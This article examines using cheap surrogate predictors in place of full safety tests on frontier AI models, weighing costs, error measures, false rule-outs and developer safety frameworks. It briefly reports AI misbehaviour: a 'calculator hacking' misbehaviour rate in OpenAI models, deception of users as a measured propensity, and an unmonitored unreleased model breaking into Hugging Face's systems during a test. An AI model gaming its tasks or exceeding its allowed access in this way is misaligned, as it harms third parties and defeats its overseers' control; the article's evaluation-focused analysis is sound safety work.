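# Using cheap predictors in place of running frontier AI models on safety tests

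## What a surrogate predictor is and what it replaces

Before a company releases a frontier AI model (one of the most capable of its time), the company and sometimes a government institute run safety tests on it. Some tests measure whether the model can do something dangerous, such as break into a computer network. Others measure how often it misbehaves, for example by deceiving its user. These tests can take days of computing and a lot of skilled labour, so evaluators have begun to predict the results from evidence that is cheaper to collect.

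A *surrogate predictor* is anything that estimates a new model's result on a test using fewer resources than the full test. For example, a developer that has just trained a model might plan to test it on a cyber range, a simulated company network that the model tries to break into as an agent, issuing commands and reading the results for hours without help. A full set of attempts takes several days. The developer already has range scores for twenty earlier models. It also has scores for all twenty-one models on a few ordinary coding and science benchmarks, which take an afternoon to run. It could fit a curve relating benchmark scores to range scores across the twenty earlier models, use the curve to estimate the new model's range score, and postpone or skip the range test. The curve is the surrogate predictor, the new model is the *target model*, and the twenty earlier models are the *source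 models*.

### What the tests output and what they cost

A dangerous-capability test measures what a model can do when it tries, and the result is usually a success rate. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests frontier models. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short hacking tasks and averaged the successes. On a longer test, a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network, the score was the average number of steps a model completed over ten runs.

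A misbehaviour test measures *propensity*, meaning how often a model does something when left to act, rather than *capability*. The result is a rate, which is often very low. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, reports how often OpenAI's models showed each of 20 kinds of misbehaviour per 100,000 turns, where a turn is one reply to a user. For one kind, which the paper calls calculator hacking, the forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 turns, but the rate was 35.2 once GPT-5.4 was in use. At the forecast rate, an evaluator would have to check about 59,000 turns to expect a single case.

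Model usage is not always the largest expense in a safety test. In November 2026, AISI ran OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy, its hardest cyber range. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports a median of 15.4 hours and $168 per solve over 12 runs, or about $2,000 in total. Building the range took five months. A predictor that learns from earlier models' scores on the range would not shorten that work, because the range must exist before anyone can score those models on it. The predictor would save only the cost of the runs, and $2,000 is little reason to skip them after five months of building.

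Prediction saves more money when evaluations are repeated. Developers test many intermediate versions of a model, each in several configurations. *EarlyEval* (2026) cites public cost records in which one pass over a software benchmark can exceed $2,200, and a development cycle may need dozens of passes. The cost also depends heavily on the model. In *EarthVerse* (2026), a benchmark of scientific agents, the same evaluation cost $3,271.57 with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and $44.19 with DeepSeek V4 Flash, a factor of 74. Testing the model whose result matters most for safety therefore tends to cost much more than testing the weaker source models.

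Tools and grading add to the cost. *FutureSim* (2026), which replays world events to test forecasting agents, reports costs of $50 to $150 per run for two mid-priced models and under $50 for a cheap language model to mark the answers. It also uses one GPU to host the search tool. Human time is harder to reduce. In the study behind RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, participants had eight hours to work on hard hacking challenges with a chatbot's help. Repeating such a study for each new model requires new participants, because the previous ones have already seen the challenges.

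### The analogy with emulators

Scientists who work with slow computer simulations have dealt with a similar problem for decades. *Analyzing Stochastic Computer Models* (Baker, Barbillon and colleagues, 2020) describes a simulation of the 2014 Ebola epidemic that follows about 4.5 million artificial Liberians through their daily contacts. One input is the probability that a contact passes on the infection, so two runs with identical inputs produce different epidemics. Nobody can run such a program at every setting of interest, so researchers run it at some settings and fit a fast statistical model, called an *emulator*, to the results.

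*Known Boundary Emulation of Complex Computer Models* (Vernon, Jackson and Cumming, 2018) defines an emulator as a predictor that gives both the expected result at an untried setting and the uncertainty of that prediction. The developer's curve from the cyber example gives only the expected result, so it is a surrogate predictor but not yet an emulator. To be one, it would also need an accurate error range.

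Baker and colleagues write one run of a noisy simulation as

y(x) = M(x) + v

Here x stands for the inputs, y(x) for the output of one run, M(x) for the average output over many runs with the same inputs, and v for the noise in that one run. In a model evaluation, the counterpart of the simulation is one complete run of the test, which includes the target model, the software that passes its commands to the tools (the harness), the test network and the scoring rule. The model alone is not enough because the same model scores differently under different harnesses. Stanford AIMS's *The Predictive AI Evaluation Competition at NeurIPS 2026*, a contest in predicting test results, accordingly treats one model under two harnesses as two separate systems.

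The inputs x are then the model, the harness and its version, the task, the reasoning effort, and the limit on tokens, which are the word fragments that a language model reads and writes. The output y is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, or a count of steps. M is the true success rate. The noise v arises mainly because a language model usually draws each token at random from a probability distribution, and one different command in the first hour can change the course of a ten-hour attack.

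For a pass-or-fail task, the variance of that noise is M(1 − M), which is largest when the model succeeds half the time. If the true success rate is 50%, the average of ten runs has a standard error of about 16 percentage points. A predictor estimates M, but the evaluator can check it only against an average of a few runs, so some of any predictor's apparent error is noise in the test.

The analogy with emulators holds well as long as the model stays the same. A token limit is a numerical setting, so an evaluator who has runs at 10 and 50 million tokens and wants the result at 60 million is doing roughly what the user of an emulator does. The analogy is weak for the most important input, the choice of model. Each new model has its own training data and methods, and nobody can place it in advance on a scale with the old ones. Evaluators instead describe models by features such as training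 compute, release date or scores on other tests, and assume that models with similar features will get similar results.

Older models' results may not predict a newer model's. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt on the Zero Energy range, while GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every run it completed. A predictor trained on results from Sol and weaker models would presumably have had only failures to learn from. People with much more information were also surprised. "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer," wrote AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, in a post that Constantin quotes.

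A Gaussian process, the usual form of emulator, predicts poorly across a jump of that kind because it relies on completed runs at nearby inputs. In the basic version that Baker and colleagues describe, the influence of those runs fades with distance, and far from all of them the estimate returns to a constant near their overall average. For a model stronger than all twenty source models, the forecast would therefore be close to the average of those twenty. An evaluator can build in a trend, but then the forecast depends on the trend continuing.

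Scientists can also choose which input values to run their simulation on, whereas evaluators can only use the models that companies have trained. *Diagnostics for Stochastic Gaussian Process Emulators* (Baker, Challenor and Eames, 2019) cites a recommendation of ten runs per input variable for simulations without noise, and cites work on noisy simulations that used up to 25 times as many. Even at ten runs per variable, twenty source models are enough for only two variables.

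*When May a Model Replace the Experiment?* (2026), a paper on surrogates for laboratory experiments and other costly measurements, describes trust in a surrogate as a "measured, perishable relationship" between the surrogate, its task and its deployment. Once the data drift, the surrogate can't be trusted until it passes a new check. Each frontier release is a drift of this kind, so evaluators should expect to recheck the predictor every time.

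### Four families of predictor

Published predictors fall into four families, which differ most usefully in what they need from the target model.

The developer's curve is the kind of predictor that works from known scores. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (Zeng and Papailiopoulos, 2026) describes a larger example, BenchPress, which uses the public scores of 84 models on 133 benchmarks to fill in a new model's missing scores from a few known ones. Other researchers run a cheaper model in the target's place. Zeng and Papailiopoulos mention Koh and colleagues, who trained a small proxy model to predict how well larger ones reason, and Park and colleagues, who had language models forecast scores from written descriptions alone. The last kind starts from a small sample of the target's own behaviour. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measured how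 likely each of 100 to 1,000 prompts was to draw out a harmful answer, then used those measurements to forecast the worst case among as many as 90,000 prompts.

| Family | What the prediction rests on | What it needs from the target model |
|---|---|---|
| Known scores | Scores of many models on many tests | A few scores on other, cheaper tests |
| Smaller or related models | Runs of a cheaper model on the test | No runs, but reason to think the two models behave alike |
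| Language-model forecasts | Written descriptions of the test and the model | No runs, only a description |
| Rates extrapolated from small samples | The target's behaviour on a modest set of prompts | Many outputs per prompt, or the probabilities the model gives to its outputs |

Forecasts from descriptions or from a smaller model can be made before the target exists, so they are useful for planning. Known scores and small samples require a working version of the target. Small samples save the least testing because they replace only the larger test that would have followed, but they are the only family in the table whose evidence always comes from the target itself.

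The known-scores family is less suited to safety tests than to ordinary benchmarks. Zeng and Papailiopoulos required scores from at least eight models to keep a benchmark in their data, whereas AISI has published Zero Energy results for only three.

A surrogate predictor differs from a *grader*, which is a program, person or language model that scores outputs the target has already produced. Williams and colleagues used GPT-5 Thinking as a grader to label the model's final reply in each conversation for misbehaviour. A cheaper grader reduces the cost of grading, but the target still has to be run to produce the outputs. Predictors also learn from graded results, so if the grader misses a certain kind of deception in the source models, the predicted score will miss it too.

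*EarlyEval* is a borderline case of a surrogate predictor. It uses the first part of an agent's run to predict whether the run will succeed, so that the evaluator can stop it early. It counts as a surrogate predictor because it estimates an outcome that has not happened yet, but it still needs the target to start every task.

### Terms for describing error

Suppose the developer's twenty source models average between 30 and 70 on the ordinary benchmarks.

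- *Interpolation* is prediction for a target that resembles the source models: here, a target that averages 55.
- *Extrapolation* is prediction for a target outside their range, usually a stronger one: here, a target that averages 85.
- The *estimation gap* is the absolute difference between the predicted and the true score. A prediction of 40% and a true score of 55% leave a gap of 15 points.
- A *prediction interval* is a range meant to hold the true result with a stated probability. A 90% interval of 25% to 60% should hold it nine times in ten.
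- *Coverage* is the share of cases in which the interval does hold the result. If 90% intervals for 20 past targets caught the true score 14 times, coverage was 70% and the intervals were too narrow.
- The *Brier score* is the mean squared difference between predicted probabilities and outcomes of 0 or 1, and lower is better. Predicting 0.8 for a task the model solves and 0.3 for one it fails gives (0.04 + 0.09) / 2 = 0.065.

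These measures can make a predictor look better than it is. Zeng and Papailiopoulos report a median estimation gap of 4.6 points for BenchPress, which is good for ordinary benchmarks, but half of its predictions miss by more than that, and a release decision may depend on one of the larger misses. The estimation gap is close to useless for rare misbehaviour. The calculator-hacking forecast of 1.7 per 100,000 turns was wrong by only about 0.03 percentage points, but it was off by a factor of 21. Williams and colleagues report the factor, which is the better choice for small rates.

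The Brier score needs a baseline for comparison. Stanford AIMS notes that always predicting 0.5 gives 0.25, but that score is very easy to beat on a hard safety test. If a model fails 95% of the tasks, a predictor that answers 0.05 every time scores 0.0475 without distinguishing the tasks the model will solve from the ones it will fail.

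## Deciding what the prediction is for and how wrong it may be

An error that is harmless for one use can be dangerous for another, so evaluators should decide how they will use a prediction before choosing a predictor. They can use it to choose which tests to run first, to allocate runs within a test, or to skip a test because the predicted score is safely low.

### Three uses, from least to most demanding

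Choosing which tests to run first requires the least accuracy from a predictor. Suppose a developer has ten dangerous-capability tests and can run two a week. It predicts all ten scores and starts with the tests whose predicted scores are highest relative to the danger threshold. The developer still runs every test, so a bad prediction only delays an important result by a few weeks. A predictor that put every score 15 points too low would produce the same schedule as a perfect one.

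A predictor must do more if it is used to decide how to divide runs among the tasks in a test. AISI's short hacking test has 70 tasks, and five attempts at each make 350 attempts per model. Suppose the target model has either a 98% or a 2% chance of solving each of 50 tasks, and a 50% chance of solving each of the other 20. Five attempts at every task give the average score a standard error of 1.56 points. Making three attempts at each of the 50 tasks and ten at each of the other 20 reduces the standard error to 1.30 points with the same total of 350. About 240 attempts divided in this proportion would be as informative as 350 spread evenly.

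The predictor is used here to identify the uncertain tasks, and some predictors help by attaching a reliability score to each prediction. If it identifies them poorly, the final score becomes noisier but not biased, as long as every task still gets a few attempts and counts equally in the average. The score can be biased if the evaluator skips the tasks the model is predicted to fail and records zeros for them.

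Ruling out a danger is the most demanding use of a prediction because no real test is run afterward that could expose a mistake. The main error to avoid is a *false rule-out*, a prediction that the target model is below a danger threshold when it would score above that threshold on the real test.

A low average error does not protect against this. If one predictor's errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 8 points, its average error is 6.4 points. A second predictor that misses by 2 points on nineteen targets out of twenty, but puts the twentieth 40 points too low, has an average error of 3.9 points. The second is probably better for scheduling tests. But if the danger threshold is 50% and each predictor gives a new model 25%, the chance that the true score is above the threshold is about 1 in 1,100 with the first predictor and 1 in 20 with the second. The twentieth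 target might well be a model like GPT-6 Astra, which solved a cyber range that its predecessor had never solved.

### When skipping a test pays

Suppose the developer from the earlier example treats a 50% success rate on its cyber range as the danger threshold, and its curve predicts 38% for the new model. Suppose also that the curve's errors are normally distributed with no bias and a standard deviation of 8 points, which should be estimated from past targets stronger than the source models. The threshold is then 12 points, or 1.5 standard deviations, above the prediction, and the probability of a false rule-out is 6.7%. If the standard deviation is 16 points, the threshold is 0.75 standard deviations above the prediction and the probability rises to 22.7%.

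Whether that is acceptable depends on the stakes. Let C be the cost of the test, including any delay to the release, and let L be the average loss when a dangerous model goes ahead as if it were safe. If p is the probability of a false rule-out, running the test costs C and skipping it costs pL on average. Skipping pays only if

pL < C, or equivalently L < C/p

With a standard deviation of 8 points, L must be below about 15C. With 16 points, it must be below about 4.4C.

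These ceilings are low. Twelve runs on AISI's hardest range cost about $2,000, and skipping a test at that price makes sense only if a miss would cost less than $30,000 in the better case or about $8,800 in the worse. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) reserves the term "severe harm" for outcomes that kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or that do economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. If a miss had even a one-in-a-million chance of leading to $100 billion in damage, the expected loss would be $100,000, so a prediction of 38% is not nearly good enough to justify skipping such a cheap test. For a study that costs $1 million, the ceiling in the better case rises to $15 million, and skipping becomes at least arguable if the chance that a miss leads to $100 billion in damage is below about 1 in 6,700.

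The calculations so far assume that the errors are unbiased. A predictor trained on weaker models may well underestimate a stronger model's score, and adding more scores from the same weak models would not correct this. Researchers who work with emulators call such a lasting systematic difference a *discrepancy*. The table shows the probability of a false rule-out when the prediction is 38%, and the largest loss at which skipping the test is still worthwhile.

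| Average underestimate | Standard deviation 8 | Standard deviation 16 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 6.7%, L below 15C | 22.7%, L below 4.4C |
| 4 points | 15.9%, L below 6.3C | 30.9%, L below 3.2C |
| 8 points | 30.9%, L below 3.2C | 40.1%, L below 2.5C |
| 12 points | 50%, L below 2C | 50%, L below 2C |

When the standard deviation is 8, an underestimate of 8 points does more damage than doubling the standard deviation. An evaluator who records only the estimation gap can't see this, because the gap doesn't show whether a prediction was too low or too high. Someone who knew the bias could add it back, but nobody knows the bias for a new frontier model in advance.

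The evaluator can also use the rule to find the highest acceptable prediction. If a miss would cost 100 times as much as the test, p must stay below 1%, so the highest acceptable prediction is 31.4% for a standard deviation of 8 points and 12.8% for 16. If a miss would cost 1,000 times as much, the limits are 25.3% and 0.6%, and hardly any model worth testing would have a predicted score as low as 0.6%. An 8-point bias lowers each limit by 8 points. The limits also depend on errors being normally distributed, which makes very large errors extremely rare. The rival predictor, with its occasional 40-point errors, would not keep p below 1% at any prediction between 10% and 50%.

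### What the developers' frameworks allow

Frontier developers publish safety frameworks that set capability thresholds and describe the safeguards a model needs once it crosses one. OpenAI's framework comes closest to letting a cheap test alone determine whether a model has crossed a threshold.

OpenAI divides its capability tests into scalable evaluations and deep dives. Scalable evaluations are automated tests of proxies for a dangerous capability. Each has an "indicative threshold", a score OpenAI chose in advance as a sign that the model may have reached the dangerous level. Deep dives are slower and include attacks by human experts, laboratory studies and outside assessments. Every covered model goes through the scalable evaluations before deployment. If it scores below the indicative thresholds, OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group may conclude that the model lacks the dangerous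 capability and recommend no further action, or it may ask for a deep dive.

The rules for this decision contain no numerical safety margin. OpenAI treats any one-time measurement as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling" on what a model may do in real use, and it commits to allowing for that uncertainty. The advisory group judges how much to allow.

These rules require runs of the covered model itself, so a surrogate predictor could not replace the scalable evaluations. At most, it could help the advisory group decide whether to order a deep dive. OpenAI makes a partial exception for models that it distils (trains to imitate another model), fine-tunes or compresses from a parent model that fell short of the "High" capability threshold. These ordinarily need no additional safety measures unless there is reason to believe that capability has risen significantly. In effect, the parent's result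 serves as the prediction for the derived model, but noticing an unexpected rise would still require some measurement.

Early evidence can also justify more caution, and an error then does much less harm. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, OpenAI (2026) described preliminary evidence that its Astra model might meet the framework's highest cyber threshold, "Critical". OpenAI had concluded that it could not rule this out, so it ran more evaluations, and on 1 September 2026 it announced in *Path to Astra* that the model did meet the threshold. If the early evidence had been wrong, OpenAI would have lost some time and money on extra testing and precautions.

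OpenAI had already made the opposite mistake with another unreleased model, which broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI was not monitoring the model because, according to OpenAI's chief scientist, the company had underestimated the model's abilities. The report mentions no formal forecast, but the effect was much like that of a false rule-out, since a low estimate of the model's abilities led OpenAI to leave out a precaution. OpenAI now requires new monitoring, which adds about 20% to computing costs, for all reinforcement learning on models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. It also announced that it was rewriting the framework, so its rules on scalable evaluations may change.

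The first version of Anthropic's policy, from 2023, set a numerical margin, a sixfold buffer in model scaling between current models and a capability threshold. Anthropic removed the figure in October 2024, explaining in the changelog of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that the science of evaluations was not mature enough for confident predictions about the right buffer. In its public history of the policy, Anthropic (2026) admitted that it had not designed its evaluations in one domain to establish the buffer and had relied on "empirical observations and rough predictions". It thought the risk was small while capabilities rose smoothly with scale, but added that quantitative predictions might become necessary later.

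Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from May 2025, also had a cheaper preliminary assessment before the comprehensive one. Version 3.4, which took effect in July 2026, has no such first stage and no numerical margin. Instead, Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months, with evaluations of the models it covers. Between reports, it must publish a new analysis if it releases a model that it judges "significantly more capable" than all those whose risks it has already analysed in public. Anthropic does not specify how to make that judgement, so a cheap predictor could influence it a great deal, and a prediction that was too low could delay the analysis by months.

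A predictor of a safety assessment can't be more conclusive than the assessment itself, and even full assessments sometimes fail to rule out a danger. In February 2026, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the company's threshold for automating AI research, but wrote that ruling this out confidently was becoming harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like. It published a report on the model's sabotage risk rather than rely on those assessments alone.

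Google DeepMind has built its margin into the test score. An earlier version of its framework introduced "early warning evaluations", each with an "alert threshold" that flags when a model may be near a critical capability level. Google DeepMind (2025) describes broader assessments that build on these tests. The current version, *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), still defines capability levels in advance and adds another kind, tracked capability levels, in certain domains.

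An alert threshold works only if the gap between it and the critical level is larger than the capability a model can gain between tests. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) point out in *Declare and Justify*, a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, that nobody has a method for predicting how large this gap is, or whether it exists. An evaluator who replaced the early-warning test with a prediction would need an even wider gap to cover the prediction's error.

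### From the test score to real harm

The cost rule treats the real test's result as the truth, but that test is also a stand-in. A simulated network stands in for a company under attack, and an exam on laboratory methods stands in for work in a laboratory. Barnett and Thiergart say that a proxy task can support a claim of safety only if a model that fails the proxy must also fail at the dangerous task. If the model could cause the same harm by another route, a low score is weak evidence of safety.

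A randomised trial in biology shows how widely test results and real-world outcomes can differ. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 novices to work in a real laboratory and compared those who had help from mid-2025 AI models with those who did not. The tasks came from synthetic biology that has both peaceful and harmful uses. The researchers registered the study in advance, fixed their statistical analysis before learning who was in which group, and used independent adjudication. Help from the models made no significant difference to whether participants completed a core set of tasks.

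Benchmark scores would have led us to expect a different result, because frontier models were already outperforming experts on written tests of laboratory protocols, troubleshooting and biological knowledge. Hong and colleagues note that such tests leave out hands-on skill. The tests also don't show whether a novice can get expert advice from a model and apply it over a long and complicated job.

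The trial doesn't show that the models gave no help. If the two groups were equal in size and half of each succeeded, a difference of less than about 16 percentage points would not have been significant. If only one in twenty succeeded, that threshold would be about 7 points. The trial also used models from mid-2025, so applying its result to a model released in late 2026 is extrapolation.

In this trial the benchmarks overstated the danger, which is a safer error than understating it. Tests can also understate danger. If evaluators fail to draw out everything a model can do, they will record a lower score than a determined attacker could reach, and a predictor trained on such scores will make the same error.

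Errors accumulate along this chain. Suppose a model's real-world ability could be measured on the same scale as its test score, and that the test's error is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 12 points. If the model actually scored 38%, the chance that its real ability was above the 50% threshold would be 15.9%. If 38% were only a prediction, with a standard deviation of 8 points, the combined standard deviation would be √(8² + 12²), or 14.4 points, and the chance would rise to 20.3%. Biases in the same direction add up faster because, unlike random errors, they don't partly cancel. If the predictor and the test were each 4 points too low, the chance would be 39%.

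The square-root formula also assumes that the two errors are independent. They aren't if, for example, the same poorly designed harness lowers the scores of both the source models and the target. The predictor might then forecast the target's test score almost perfectly, even though both the forecast and the score are far below what the target could achieve with a better harness.

An imperfect test prevents less of the expected loss, so the cost rule favors skipping it more often. If the cyber range catches only 60% of the models that would be dangerous in reality, running it prevents only 60% of the expected loss, and the ceiling on L in the first example rises from 15C to 25C. Improving the test is usually a better response than skipping it.

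### Stating the assumptions, and why some proxy is unavoidable

Barnett and Thiergart argue that regulators should make developers list and justify the assumptions behind their safety evaluations, and submit the justifications to outside experts. If the justifications are inadequate, they argue, development should stop. The assumptions include that the evaluations cover all the ways a model could cause harm, that the proxy tasks are valid, and that evaluators made an adequate effort to draw out the model's abilities. Claims about future models also assume that forecasts are accurate. A good track record could support that last assumption, but Barnett and Thiergart saw no such record in 2024 and warned that models might become dangerous before there were enough generations of them to build one. The early record since then is mixed. For example, the forecast by Williams and colleagues for calculator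 hacking was far too low.

Freiesleben and Zezulka (2026), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, give a more general reason for writing assumptions down. They express the step from a benchmark score to a conclusion as

M(F) ∧ A → I

where M(F) stands for the measurements of a set of models F, A for the additional assumptions, and I for the inference. The score supports the conclusion only together with the assumptions. Their procedure is to define the inference, specify the conditions under which it holds, collect evidence for and against those conditions, and then narrow the inference to what the evidence supports.

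For the developer with the cyber range, the intended inference might be "this model can't break into a well-defended company network". It needs at least these conditions:

- The curve's errors on the new model resemble its errors on earlier targets.
- The harness draws out about as much ability as an attacker could.
- The range is no harder than the networks that matter.

The first condition is the most doubtful. The usual statistical guarantee for test scores assumes that cases are drawn independently from a single distribution, and a new frontier model is not a random draw from the older ones. The developer might have to settle for a claim like "if the curve is about as accurate for this model as it was for earlier ones, this model would probably succeed in fewer than half its attempts on our range with our harness". That claim is a reasonable basis for deciding what to test next, but a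 weak one for deciding whether to release the model.

One objection is that every safety evaluation relies on some proxy. Nobody can let a model attempt a real biological attack to see whether it succeeds, and a regulator who insisted on firm justification for every assumption would probably have to reject all existing tests. OpenAI also defends its automated evaluations partly by saying that it now releases models too often to rely on slower methods. Barnett and Thiergart accept part of the objection. They think evaluations are worth running even when nobody can justify the assumptions, because the results are still informative, but they would not let a developer use those results to argue that a model is safe.

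The objection supports using tests more than it supports predicting their results. The developer can't stage a real attack, so it has to rely on a proxy such as the cyber range. But it can run the range, so needing that proxy doesn't justify adding a second one by predicting the range's result.

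## Predicting a model's scores from scores already known

An evaluator can run the target model on only part of a test and infer the rest of the results. If scores on other tests are available, the evaluator can instead skip the test and predict the result from those scores. Researchers have developed both methods mostly on ordinary benchmarks, where thousands of scores are public.

### Running part of a test

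When many earlier models have answered every question in a test, their answers show which questions are hard and which abilities each question needs. Item response theory, a family of statistical models long used for exams such as the SAT, turns that record into predictions. Maia Polo, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *tinyBenchmarks*, write the probability that a model answers a question correctly as

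P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a·θ + b))

Here θ is the model's ability, a is how strongly success on the question depends on that ability, and a higher b makes the question harder. If the test draws on several abilities, θ and a are lists of numbers, and a·θ is the sum of each ability multiplied by its weight in a. The evaluator estimates a and b for every question from the earlier models' answers and then holds them fixed. The new model answers a subset of the questions, and the evaluator chooses the θ that makes those answers most probable.

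Suppose an easy question has a = 1 and b = 0, and a hard one has a = 2 and b = 2. A model with θ = 1 has a 73% chance of answering the easy question correctly and a 50% chance on the hard one, so its expected score on the pair is 62%. A model with θ = 2 has an 88% chance on each. The chance rises more on the hard question because its a is larger.

Suppose a hacking test has 30 tasks like the easy question and 40 like the hard one. The evaluator runs only the easy tasks, and the model solves 22 of them. The most probable θ is 1.01, which gives the model a 51% chance of solving each hard task, so it would be expected to solve about 20 of the 40. Adding the 22 easy tasks it solved gives a predicted score of 42 out of 70, or 60%.

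This prediction is less certain than it looks. With thirty tasks, the standard error of θ is about 0.41. Moving θ down or up by that much gives a success rate of 31% or 70% on the hard tasks, and a full score of 49% or 71%. Running some tasks of each kind would reduce this uncertainty a lot.

The method also needs earlier models that solved some of the hard tasks. If every earlier model failed a task, we can tell from the data that its difficulty, b, is large, but not how large. Before GPT-6 Astra, any sufficiently high difficulty would have fitted GPT-5.6 Sol's failures on AISI's Zero Energy range, and the forecast for Astra would have depended on which value we chose.

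Anchor Points, an earlier method by Vivek and colleagues, groups questions on which models tend to behave alike, runs one question from each group and weights it by the group's size. Maia Polo and colleagues adapted this method and combined it with item response theory. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test with about 14,000 questions, they estimated a model's accuracy from 100 chosen questions with an average error of about 2 points. If the true accuracy were 70%, 100 random questions would give an average error of about 3.7 points, so choosing the questions well reduced the error roughly as much as tripling a random sample would. They warned that the groups can be misleading when the pattern of right and wrong answers changes over time. Zhang, Dorner and Hardt later compared eleven methods for predicting scores from a subset of questions and found that the predictions were reliable only for models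 that performed similarly to those used for fitting.

Estimating a model's full score from a subset of questions is less useful for safety tests. Cutting MMLU to 100 questions removes 99% of the work, but AISI's short hacking test has only 70 tasks. The evaluator also needs task-by-task results from many earlier models, which companies rarely publish for dangerous capabilities.

### From some tests to others

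BenchPress, the method of Zeng and Papailiopoulos, needs only overall scores. Public sources fill 2,604 of the 11,172 cells in its table of 84 models by 133 benchmarks, or 23.3%. BenchPress estimates the others in five steps:

1. It converts each percentage score s to log(s / (100 − s)), known as the logit. A score of 50% becomes 0, 90% becomes 2.2 and 99% becomes 4.6. The rise from 90% to 99% therefore counts for slightly more than the rise from 50% to 90%, which is reasonable because the model has cut its failures by a factor of ten.
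2. It rescales each benchmark's known scores to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.
3. It calculates an offset for each model and each benchmark, meaning how far their average known score lies from the overall average. Step 2 has already set the benchmark averages to zero, so here the model offsets do nearly all the work.
4. It fits a remainder for the strengths and weaknesses that the offsets miss. Each model gets two numbers, u₁ and u₂, each benchmark gets v₁ and v₂, and the remainder is u₁v₁ + u₂v₂. The program holds the benchmarks' numbers fixed while it solves for the models' numbers, then does the reverse, and repeats. A small penalty on large values keeps it from fitting noise.
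5. It adds the offsets and the remainder, then reverses the rescaling and the logit to get a percentage.

Suppose the known scores on a benchmark have a mean logit of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A new model has an offset of 0.8, with u₁ = 1 and u₂ = −0.5, and the benchmark has v₁ = 0.6 and v₂ = 0.4. The remainder is (1 × 0.6) + (−0.5 × 0.4) = 0.4. Adding the offset gives a total of 1.2, so the predicted score is 77%. With the offset alone, it would be 69%.

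Zeng and Papailiopoulos tried different numbers of factors, and two gave the lowest error on hidden scores, even when they removed the 17 newest models and predicted each one separately. In the completed table, the largest factor was general capability. Scores on all 133 benchmarks rose with it, which suggests that most public benchmarks largely measure how good a model is overall. The other factor separated long-context and coding tests from web-search and competition-mathematics tests.

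### How accurate the predictions are

The median error of 4.6 points comes from an experiment that hid half of each model's known scores. Using the benchmark's average as the prediction for every model gave an error of about 10 points. GPT-5.5's error was 3.5 points when it was given scores from five similar models and the real names of the models and benchmarks, but it may have been reproducing published results from its training data.

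More data has not helped much so far. Zeng and Papailiopoulos updated the table in August 2026 to 129 models, 253 benchmarks and 4,905 scores, and the median error fell only to 4.43. Some of the remaining error is probably noise, because the table mixes scores from different harnesses, and changing the harness can move a score by more than 5 points.

In a harder experiment, the researchers imitated the release of a new model. For each of 27 models, from DeepSeek-R1 to GPT-5.1, they fitted BenchPress only to models released earlier, gave it a few randomly chosen scores from the new model and used it to predict the rest. The median error was 9.20 points with one known score, 4.83 with five and 2.57 with ten.

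The last figure, 2.57, understates the prediction error because the calculation counts each revealed score as a prediction with zero error. Grok 3 Beta had 21 scores, so after ten were revealed, the median over all 21 was just the smallest error among the eleven real predictions, 0.5 points. This effect is much smaller for models with more scores. With ten scores known, the error was 5.7 points for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had 79 scores, and 4.2 for both GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had more than 60 each. For a model with many tests still to run, an evaluator should expect an error closer to these numbers than to 2.57.

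The error also depends on which scores are known. Five benchmarks chosen to be informative (GPQA Diamond, Humanity's Last Exam, Codeforces, MMLU-Pro and ARC-AGI-1) brought the median error down to 3.93 points, and five cheap ones brought it down to 4.55. Both figures again count the known scores as zero error. The researchers chose the benchmarks using the same table on which they measured the error, so a new table might favour different ones.

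Zeng and Papailiopoulos then tested 16 possible explanations for why some scores are easier to predict than others, and eight held up on both of their error measures.

| | Easier to predict when |
|---|---|
| Benchmark | Many models have scores on it |
| Benchmark | Another benchmark's scores follow it closely |
| Benchmark | Models' scores on it do not vary much |
| Model | It has many known scores |
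| Model | Another model has a very similar profile |
| Model | The table contains recently released models |
| Model | It is a reasoning model |
| Model | It scores highly in general |

Scores on one benchmark did not predict scores on another detectably better when both covered the same subject, and one model's scores did not predict another's detectably better when both models came from the same developer. A maths test can be a good guide to a coding test if the same models do well on both.

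Most of these conditions are unfavourable for a test like Zero Energy, whose three published results span the full range of possible scores. The target is also the kind of model least likely to have a close match in the table. It should help that the target is a high-scoring reasoning model, but the evidence for this is averaged over ordinary benchmarks, where strong models often all score near the top.

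BenchPress also estimates how reliable each prediction is. A small neural network is trained to predict the size of the error from how much a set of alternative predictors disagree and how many scores and close matches the table contains. The median error was 1.83 points on the fifth of predictions it rated most reliable, and 3.10 points on the most reliable 60%. An evaluator could sensibly save money on ordinary benchmarks by accepting the predictions rated reliable and spending the testing budget on the rest.

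### How many of the benchmarks are safety tests

Only one of the 133 benchmarks is labelled a safety test. This is the safety suite from OLMES, an open evaluation system, and it mainly checks whether models refuse harmful requests. CyberGym, which tests whether agents can reproduce known software vulnerabilities, is also relevant to dangerous capability, though Zeng and Papailiopoulos list it among the agentic tests. A few others measure how often models make things up. The median error of 4.6 points therefore almost entirely reflects predictions about mathematics, coding, knowledge and ordinary agent work.

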